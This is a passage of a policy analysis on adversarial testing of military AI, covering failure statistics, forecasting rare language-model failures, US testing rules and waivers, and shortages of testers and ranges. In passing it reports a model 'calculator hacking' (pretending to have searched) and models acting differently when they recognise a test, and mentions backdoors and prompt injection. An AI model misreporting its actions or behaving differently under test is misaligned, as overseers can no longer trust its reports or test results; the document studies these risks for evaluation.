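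Taddeo and colleagues conclude that tests during design and development are at best a partial guide to robustness in service. The number of possible conditions isn't enough to justify this conclusion, because one test can sometimes cover many of them. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible load, but a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will normally hold 39. A neural network's correct answer on one input doesn't guarantee correct answers on similar inputs, because a change too small for a person to see can turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. This is a strong argument against any claim that no attack will work. It is a much weaker argument against estimates of ordinary performance, because 299 randomly chosen flights give the same bound on the failure rate however many kinds of flight are possible.

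Formal verification can provide some of the assurance that testing can't, because it proves mathematically that every input in a defined set leads to an acceptable output, without trying the inputs one by one. For example, a very simple detector might report a truck whenever 2*a* − *b* is above 0.5, where *a* and *b* measure two features of a picture. If *a* is between 0.6 and 0.8 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible value of 2*a* − *b* is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the detector will report a truck for all of the infinitely many combinations in those ranges.

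Verification tools can carry ranges like these through the layers of a neural network, but the ranges tend to widen, which makes large networks hard to verify. A proof about small changes in brightness doesn't cover stripes. To prove that no disguise will work, engineers would have to define in pixels every picture that contains a truck, and nobody knows how to do that. Engineers can more easily verify a simple program that limits what the AI can do, such as one that overrides any command to fly below a minimum altitude. That proof holds whatever the AI has learned, as long as the altitude reading is correct.

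A force can also restrict the conditions in which it uses a system. Suppose a drone's missions involve four kinds of weather, three kinds of light, five kinds of terrain and five kinds of target. Showing 99% success separately in all 300 combinations would take 89,700 flights without a failure. If the force used the drone only by day, against one kind of target, in two kinds of weather and over two kinds of terrain, four combinations would remain, and 1,196 such flights would be enough.

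Such limits help only if somebody can tell when a mission has crossed them, so they protect better against bad weather than against deception. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather. Its crew can check the temperature with a thermometer, but they have no instrument for detecting misleading paint on a truck. The National Academies also say that AI models can't reliably detect data unlike their training data. For backdoors, where testing every possible trigger is intractable, they recommend software that monitors for falling performance during use. Testers can check this software by simulating a backdoor attack.

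### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are unlikely to show up in an affordable test but likely to occur once a system is widely used. A language model that gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000 has a 99% chance of passing a test of 1,000 requests. Over 100,000 requests, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. This probability can be above zero even if every answer so far has been safe. They then measured how the highest probability grew as they added prompts.

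For example, suppose the riskiest of 10 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10^4 tries, and the riskiest of 100 does so once in 10^3. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 1.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, or one harmful answer in about 49 tries. Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of trend to the ten riskiest prompts in each sample.

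The method was tested on Claude models with prompts that asked for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 34% of such forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The test prompts came from the same source as the later ones, and the simulated attackers did not adapt.

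Several teams have since found more efficient ways to measure rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version fails 10% of the time, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those failures, the real failure rate is 0.01%. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the team also found that rewording a request, even innocently, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, and an enemy can try many wordings.

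Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure failures that safety training has made rare. They partly reverse the training's effects, going past the original model if necessary, until the failures are common enough to count, and then work back to the rate in the finished model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating a rate that low directly would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Testers need access to the model's output probabilities from before and after safety training, and must specify the failure in advance.

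OpenAI has forecast the behaviour of whole models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, then checked the forecasts against real use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

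Williams and colleagues made their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

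An armed force could replay recordings from earlier missions through a new model in a similar way. This would be harder for a drone than for a chatbot, because what a drone sees next depends on where it has just flown. Replays would also still miss very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

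### How a valid result expires

An update can introduce failures that earlier tests could not have found. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a clean test record for the previous model would not have ruled it out in the new one. After an update, testers have to count passed tests from zero again, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour they tested. Frequent changes, like those to the X-62A's software during its early flights, may be sensible in development, but they prevent any one version from building up a long test record.

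Changes around the model can invalidate a test result even if the model itself stays the same. According to the National Academies, dirt on a sensor, gradual changes in a landscape, or an update to the sensor's software can slowly degrade performance. A force that tracks only changes to the AI would miss all of these.

The enemy can also adapt. In autumn 2023, Russian crews began laying tyres on bombers at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. If a model had been tested only on bare aircraft, its passed tests would not show that it could identify the covered ones. Moore's main concern was the speed of retraining, because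 if it takes six months, the Russians can put something else on the wings the next day.

Moore gave no detection rates, and The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* described the tyres' effectiveness as unknown. The tyres are better evidence that an enemy will try to fool image recognition than that this trick works.

An AI pilot's test record would lose its value against a new kind of opponent, as the record of Ukraine's interceptor drones did in 2026. In April 2024, Brave1 asked companies for interceptors that could engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometres per hour, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). By May 2026, Ukrainian interceptors were destroying more than 3,500 drones a month. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine began to shoot down fewer Russian drones after the jets appeared,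 according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Texty.org.ua. Texty.org.ua blames Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. The interceptors hadn't become worse, but their success against targets flying at 150 kilometres per hour was little evidence of how they would perform against much faster ones.

Such changes can come faster than a thorough test. Gândul's *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO* reports drone analyst Samuel Bendett's estimate that Russia and Ukraine develop new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. At ten flights a day, 299 clean flights take 30 days. Testers could fly 59 in six days, but that would show only that the success rate is at least 95%. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, the transcript of a panel discussion,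 Moore describes exercises in which Central Command's staff try out new software every 90 days, about as long as the slowest of Bendett's cycles.

A result can also be misleading from the start, because some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme argues in *STADS* that testing can show their absence with a likelihood that testers can calculate. This holds for a fuzzer that keeps generating inputs in the same way, but an enemy has no reason to stay within the range of inputs that the testers tried.

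A red team can prove that a weakness exists without assuming anything about future inputs. If the team paints a truck and the drone repeatedly misses the painted truck but detects the same truck unpainted, that version of the drone has a weakness, however many other flights went well. Repeated flights matter because a single miss might have another cause, such as a loose cable.

A passed test is evidence only about the attacks that testers tried, and so is a low estimate of exploitability or a low score for SABER's red team. If 60 paint patterns fail to fool the drone, the force has learned how the drone handles those 60 and, to some extent, similar patterns.

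## Which rules require these tests, and who can waive them

If a rule only requires "testing", a developer can satisfy it with an easy test. A stronger rule would require a competent opponent, specify who supplies it and at what stage, and set a consequence if the system loses. It would also be hard to waive in a hurry.

How easily officials can set a rule aside depends on where it comes from. A statute binds a defence ministry until the legislature changes it. The ministry can rewrite or waive a directive, which is an order to its own staff. Guidance describes good practice, and staff may depart from it. A government that breaks a voluntary pledge mainly risks embarrassment.

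Even inside the Pentagon, people treat these rules differently. In 2021 the department circulated six tenets for responsible AI, which stress verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of military AI projects, on the tenets' status: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." The clearest American requirement to test weapons against an enemy who fights back is stronger than a memo, but it is still only a directive.

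### Directive 3000.09 and the adaptive enemy

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person picks the targets. Both must go through developmental and operational testing that provides "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

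An adaptive adversary studies a weapon and responds to it, like Russian troops who paint stripes on their trucks and later try swirls. Painting trucks is clearly practicable, but playing a million practice games against the target, as the attacker that beat KataGo did, might not be. The directive doesn't specify how capable an opponent testers should assume, and a service that is short of time has a reason to assume a weak one.

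In the original 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries, and did not mention countermeasures in that clause. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called the 2023 wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no number of passed tests can ensure that every new attack will fail. But the department set no numerical threshold, so a service could claim sufficient confidence after 59 clean flights or after 2,995. The 2023 text still uses "ensure" in its section on testing, which leaves some doubt about which standard applies.

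The service that owns the weapon has to run the tests, and the Pentagon's operational test office evaluates the results for the programmes it oversees. The directive doesn't mention red teams or prescribe particular attacks on AI. Testers have to consult the department's 2024 manual on testing AI and its 2025 guidebook for both, though the guidebook only recommends red teams.

Much military AI falls outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. The agents the Army is buying to defend its networks are therefore exempt, although Taddeo and Floridi wanted sparring to be compulsory in cyber defence. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition of an autonomous weapon that would cover both the drone that delivers the explosive and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

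### Approval before fielding, and how to skip it

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use). Before development, they check that the service has planned tests that include possible enemy action. Before fielding, they check that the tests assessed how the weapon performs under those conditions, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

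If the officials refuse, the service may not field the weapon. They have to confirm that testers assessed it under possible enemy action, but the directive sets no minimum score. A weapon that lost to its red team could therefore still enter service if the officials judged the remaining risk acceptable.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval. Neither do autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects rather than people and an operator can intervene. Many counter-drone systems probably qualify for this exemption. The testing requirements still apply to all these weapons, but no panel of senior officials checks that the service has met them.

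More weapons may need approval in future. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026. Humans currently start actions, but the new doctrine describes a future in which AI starts them while a human monitors. A semi-autonomous weapon that worked this way would become autonomous and need senior approval, unless another exemption applied. A Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

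A modified weapon needs new approval if the changes take it outside what officials originally approved, for example because it must now face substantially different countermeasures. Engineers who retrain a drone to recognise newly striped trucks might therefore need new approval. If they leave the drone unchanged, they don't need it, even though the stripes have made the old test results less relevant. The service must instead monitor for changes like the stripes and work out whether they call for more tests.

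The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approval in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements so, taken literally, a weapon must still be tested even if the senior officials who would check the tests do not review it.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days after issuing such a waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws). The section gives the committees no power to block a waiver, and the weapon could have been in combat for a month before they heard of it. But the duty also covers any later directive that replaces 3000.09, so the department can't avoid it by issuing a new directive.

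The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. It also ordered yearly reviews. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, or whether a new version would keep the words about adaptive adversaries.

### What Congress has required

Congress dealt with hacking before it dealt with AI. In the 2016 defence authorisation act, it told the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every major weapon system by the end of 2019 and develop ways to reduce the risks. Such an evaluation might find a weak password on a drone's ground station, but not a flaw that lets painted trucks fool the drone's AI.

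The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense until 16 June 2026 (180 days) to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them against corruption and unauthorised manipulation.

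This comes close to a statutory requirement for adversarial testing of AI, but Congress did not list physical deception by an opponent, such as painting a truck to fool a drone, among the threats to be covered. The listed threats include tampering with a model, copying it, attacking it through suppliers, and prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into the material a language model reads. The list isn't exhaustive, so the department could add physical deception, but it could also satisfy the wording without testing for it.

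Section 1512 also required the department to report to the armed services committees of both houses by 31 August 2026 on how well its AI security works and where the gaps are. The law does not require anyone to publish the report, and it is unclear whether the department delivered it.

Section 1513 requires the department to write a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI, and to put the requirements into its contracts. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) shows that the framework must cover poisoned data, tampering and theft. Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework but required a progress update by 16 June 2026. It also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A company could cite that clause to oppose an expensive test, though a tester could cite it to support one by pointing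 to what a poisoned model might do.

Section 1533 creates a team to oversee the assessment of AI models across the department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team must develop a framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Whether the framework leads to adversarial testing depends on what the team puts in it.

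In Section 1507, Congress also required the Secretary to provide it with a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests. The section does not require any programme to undergo red-team testing.

The main American rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Strength | Opponent | Stage | If the system does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 act, cyber evaluation | Statute | None specified | Major weapons, by the end of 2019 | The department must develop ways to reduce the risk |
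| 2026 act, section 1512 | Statute | None specified, but the policy must include testing standards | Whole life of the system | No consequence specified |
| 2026 act, section 1513 | Statute | None specified | Contracts with AI suppliers | No consequence specified |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Statute | Depends on the new framework | Development and purchase | Depends on the new framework |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding directive | An adaptive adversary | Development and before fielding | Senior officials may refuse approval |
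| 2024 manual on testing AI | Department manual | Deliberate techniques for defeating AI | Operational testing | Counts against the system's survivability |
| 2025 guidebook | Guidance | Simulated enemies, adversary AI and red teams | Development and in service | Analysts work out the effect on the mission |

The statutes are the hardest rules to waive, but they are the least specific about who should attack the system. The guidebook, which programmes do not have to follow, describes the opponents in the most detail.

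A 2027 act could change this, but Congress had not passed one by mid-November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate's version failed a procedural vote. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If the compromise isn't law by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a Congress under Democratic control starts again.

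The Senate's bill would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority over its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would know the missions well and could test quickly, but it would have a conflict of interest because it would want the systems it was testing. The House bill has no such provision.

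### Orders to move faster

KJZZ reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it set a target of deploying new AI models within 30 days of public release.

The board can waive any non-statutory requirement, and few of the testing rules are statutes. The directive's own waiver clause doesn't cover its testing requirements, but the board could apparently waive those too, along with the manual on testing AI. It is also debatable whether Congress would be told of such waivers, because Section 1061 covers waivers "under" Directive 3000.09 and the department might argue that the board issued its waivers under the strategy instead.

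The 30-day target leaves little time for testing. At ten trial missions a day, showing a 99% success rate would take all 30 days and leave no time for repairs, and testers would have to start again with the next model.

President Trump's June memorandum promotes both speed and testing. It directs the national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires them to test AI and ensure that it is robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

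The deadlines offer some support for that reading. Faster purchasing procedures and standard methods for testing AI were both due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, so agencies could be buying models more quickly before they had agreed how to test them. Red-teaming appears only as an option. Agencies must form partnerships with AI companies to protect advanced models from theft and other threats, and these partnerships "may include" joint red-team exercises. Such exercises would help secure the models but wouldn't show how a weapon containing one performs in battle. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so only the President's staff or Congress can press an agency that misses a deadline.

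#### The counter-drone memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further for counter-drone weapons after a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases. In a memo of 28 September, he told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version of 5 November requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

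ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* gives the main changes to the approval process:

- An official who rejects a request must provide a signed explanation. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office.
- Officials must use existing test results and clearances from other services and agencies to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat.
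- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues.

None of this abolishes testing, and the shortest approval times are for systems that have already passed their tests. The department also rules out breaking the law or compromising public safety in its announcement, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

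The memo changes what an official risks by being cautious, because anyone who refuses has to sign an explanation and report the refusal to the task force. The announcement mentions no similar record for someone who approves a system too early, although commanders are supposed to weigh both the risk of using a system and the risk of delay.

Reusing test results makes sense for questions such as whether a jammer interferes with a base's own radios. It is riskier for judging how well a system performs against an enemy. Ukraine's interceptors did well against slow drones, but that record was little help in predicting their performance once Russia sent jets. The memo addresses this risk by limiting reuse to the same threat, so a lot depends on who decides whether two threats are the same.

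### The dispute over speed

Hegseth blames most of the delay on the department itself. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," the memo states. A force without a counter-drone system is exposed to drones until approval comes, and a slow review doesn't account for that exposure. The revised targeting doctrine argues more broadly that the pace of future wars and enemies' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

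Some advocates of speed also want to replace paper reviews with tougher trials. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to set up a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that the department would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. They also promised that nobody would declare a system ready on paper.

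Competitions and exercises can be good adversarial tests if the opponent is trying to win. Combat has the most realistic opponent, but failures there harm soldiers and civilians, and the results arrive too late to decide whether to field a weapon. Directive 3000.09 treats a prototype in operational use as fielded, so a service couldn't avoid the approval requirement by calling a combat deployment an experiment.

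The best-known argument for waiting came from a supplier, Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. His objection rests on evidence rather than principle, so better test results could in theory answer it. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any such model in an autonomous weapon.

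The June memorandum has since limited what a supplier can do about its doubts. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a system mid-mission, but it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous flaw after delivery has to persuade the government to act.

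Whether to test a system before deploying it depends largely on what happens when it fails. Suppose drones raid a base ten times a month. A new defence system would stop half the raids if deployed as delivered, or 80% after three months of testing and repairs. After six months, the enemy might switch to a new drone against which the system is useless.

| Policy | Raids stopped in a year | Raids stopped if the enemy switches after six months |
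|---|---|---|
| Use the system as delivered | 60 | 30 |
| Test and repair it first | 72 | 24 |
| Use it while testing and repairing it | 87 | 39 |

Testing a system before using it works better than never testing it if the threat stays the same, but worse if the enemy changes quickly. Using the system while testing it works best in both cases, which is the argument for interim approval. This works because a raid that gets past the system would have succeeded without it, so a failure here does no extra harm.

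The answer can change if the system itself can cause harm. Suppose it fires, as delivered, on a friendly aircraft in one raid out of 100. Over three months and 30 raids, the chance of at least one such incident is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30). But the base stops 15 more raids than it would by testing first. Commanders might accept that risk in a war but not beside a civilian airport.

Officials might also not know how large the risk is. They may grant interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, but even after a trial of 20 raids with no incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 incidents per 100 raids.

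The case for speed is therefore strongest for defences that do nothing when they fail, and weakest for weapons that choose among targets near civilians. Hegseth's memo covers only counter-drone systems, some of which can themselves cause harm, but the board set up in January can waive rules for any kind of AI.

Quicker tests would remove part of the conflict. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 GAO urged the department to update its testing policies so that troops could get weapons sooner, and made 13 recommendations. Using automated attackers to retest known flaws after each update could save weeks while still testing the weapon against an opponent.

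### Britain, NATO, the UN talks and China

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. As a directive, it binds the ministry's staff but not Parliament, and the ministry can revise it. It covers the whole life of an AI system, including verification and validation, and makes named senior officers responsible for how each part of the ministry uses AI.

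The principles of responsible use that NATO allies adopted in 2021 require testing and assurance of an AI application's safety, security and robustness throughout its life. They leave the details to alliance and national certification procedures, and don't require tests against an opponent or set a penalty for non-compliance. The political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 also calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing". More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it has no legal force.

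A treaty could impose stronger duties. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, and their expert group had a mandate to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text. It was working only on elements of a possible agreement, which would not bind any state until states turned them into a treaty and joined it. The talks have focused more on human control and the law of war than on how to test weapons.

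China has published much less than the United States about how it tests military AI. In a 2021 position paper, it called on countries to make military AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, to strengthen safety assessment, and to keep weapons under human control. Outsiders can't tell from this policy statement whether a Chinese drone has to face a red team before it enters service. China has not endorsed the 2023 declaration.

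The American rules, NATO's principles and the 2023 declaration don't require armed forces to test their AI against an ally's. No other country appears to require such tests either, although armed forces may have unpublished rules. Allies do test one another's systems, as Australian scientists did at TORVICE, but they do so by agreement, so a country can decline if it expects its weapon to lose.

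## Shortages of testers, test ranges, access and time

Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an adaptive adversary, which need some people to play the adversary and others to judge whether the test was hard enough. The Pentagon's operational test office, which is largely responsible for that judgement, lost about two-thirds of its civilian posts in 2025.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

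Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader, according to Military Times (2025).

The office has since regained some posts. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists its authorised civilian positions:

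| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber branch has almost recovered, but the land and air branches, which probably oversee most ground vehicles and drones, have recovered least.

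The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons according to GAO. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about 3 to nearly 6 in June 2025. It had fallen to about 4 in January 2026, assuming the list of programmes had not changed again.

In August 2026, members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They put the budget cut at almost 80% and the original number of civilian posts at 126, not 89, and did not mention the partial recovery. They also quoted GAO's interviews with the remaining staff, some of whom had taken on programmes in areas of warfare they did not know. A naval specialist, for example, might be able to check the statistics of a drone test but not realise that the jamming was too weak.

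The armed services still run the tests, so the cuts mainly reduced independent oversight. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* said weapons might reach troops faster as a result, but with less scrutiny. GAO concluded that the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented shortfalls had increased. Nobody can yet say by how much, because such shortfalls don't appear in the statistics.

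In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses for rapid prototyping and fielding. GAO reported concerns that the services might be choosing such routes to avoid operational tests.

### Ten AI projects and three specialists

For a report of 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ. The ten projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance.

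Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This isn't necessarily bad news, because a team that looks for risks will usually find some, and the other four teams may not have looked as hard. It is more worrying that three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. If no one does, an enemy could find a new way to fool it without the developers noticing.

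Four also said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Most had taken at least the first steps towards following the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

Ten projects are too few for precise estimates. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects giving that answer.

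Officials told GAO they wanted more help from people who understood the tenets. In 2023, the division that teaches the tenets had permission to hire ten people, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but had not done so by 22 October.

### Why few people can do the whole job

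The National Security Agency certifies the Pentagon's conventional cyber red teams. No current public data show how many teams are certified or how many requests they turn down, so the size of any shortage is unclear.

In March 2025 DARPA told bidders for SABER that no part of the Defense Department had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting or employing AI red teams, so there was no standard for counting them.

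The necessary skills come from different careers. People learn to attack AI models mostly in universities and technology companies, and learn electronic warfare on military or defence-industry equipment that is often secret. Learning how a crew behaves under pressure usually takes time with a military unit. If one in five people who can attack models also knew electronic warfare, one in five of those had operational experience, and one in four of that smaller group held a clearance, 1 in 100 people who can attack models would meet all the requirements.

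SABER gets round the shortage of testers by hiring specialists and combining them into one team. DARPA told bidders that a company offering only cyber skills would be competitive. This widens the pool of possible testers, but the specialists still have to learn one another's methods. For example, someone who designs a misleading pattern needs to know what the jamming specialists will do to the drone's other sensors.

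Security clearances further limit who can do the testing. Everyone at a SABER exercise needs at least a SECRET clearance, and a lead contractor must be able to store SECRET material before it wins the contract. A three-person start-up with a new way to fool cameras probably lacks the approved storage that a large defence company already has, but it could join as a subcontractor. Foreign researchers who are permanent residents may do some of the work, but only if they are kept separate from anything classified.

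It is also unclear how many people the Pentagon already employs who could test AI. GAO found that the department had not defined who counts as an AI worker or which positions require AI skills, according to FEDweek. The department cut about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly 10% of the total, and Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that it had no plan to review the effects. Some of the people in those posts may have been able to test AI, but nobody can count them without a definition of an AI worker.

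### What a test range has to reproduce

A range for testing a drone's AI needs targets, decoys that resemble them, and harmless objects that the drone should ignore. It also needs bad weather and interference like the enemy's. Most of these are easy to provide one at a time, but the drone also needs to be tested against combinations of them. A drone that can cope with fog or jamming alone may have no obvious way to work out where it is when jamming blocks its satellite navigation and fog hides the ground.

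Jamming is the hardest to arrange because radio signals travel beyond the test range. A signal that blocks a drone's navigation can also affect airliners and emergency services, so testers may transmit only on agreed frequencies, at agreed times and at limited power.

Testers can partly compensate for a weak jammer by moving it closer to the drone. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a 1-watt jammer 100 metres away is as strong at the drone as a 100-watt jammer a kilometre away. But if the drone then flies 50 metres towards the jammer, the nearby signal becomes four times as strong, while the distant one rises by only about 11%. Software that copes with the enemy's steadier interference might therefore fail on the range, or the reverse. Testers can also feed interference straight into the receiver in a shielded room, where they can make it as strong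 as they like, but the drone can't fly there.

Remote sites allow more testing. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tested small, long-range attack drones in Alaska in 2025 for a project meant to show they could withstand jamming. According to DroneXL (2025), the trials instead showed how far American drones lagged behind. The project had chosen four companies in seven months with $16 million, but the armed services hesitated to buy because each wanted a drone for its own needs.

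A realistic test enemy now needs more than jammers. Small Wars Journal's *Learning Under Fire at Home* (2026) describes how special operators at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida imitated a drone attack of the kind seen in Ukraine. Some drones used radios that hop between frequencies, others trailed fibre-optic cables, and the operators launched some remotely over a mobile phone network. Jamming has no effect on signals in a fibre-optic cable, so a defence that passed a test against radio-controlled drones could still fail against drones controlled by cable.

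Safety rules limit tests with many vehicles. A drone whose AI miscalculates its position may leave the range, so testers need a reliable way to bring it down. They usually use a separate radio link that they must not jam, which means the test never cuts the drone off completely. A test with 50 drones needs more airspace and more observers, and two drones avoiding the same obstacle may hit each other.

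Simulation can partly make up for these shortages. Testers can fly three real drones and add 47 simulated ones to the data the real drones receive, or simulate thousands of missions in winter weather without waiting for winter. But they still have to check the simulation against enough real flights to learn where it is wrong. For example, the US Army's 10th Mountain Division found that the Ghost X reconnaissance drone needed better power management in extreme cold. A simulator would have predicted this only if its developers had modelled the battery correctly at those temperatures.

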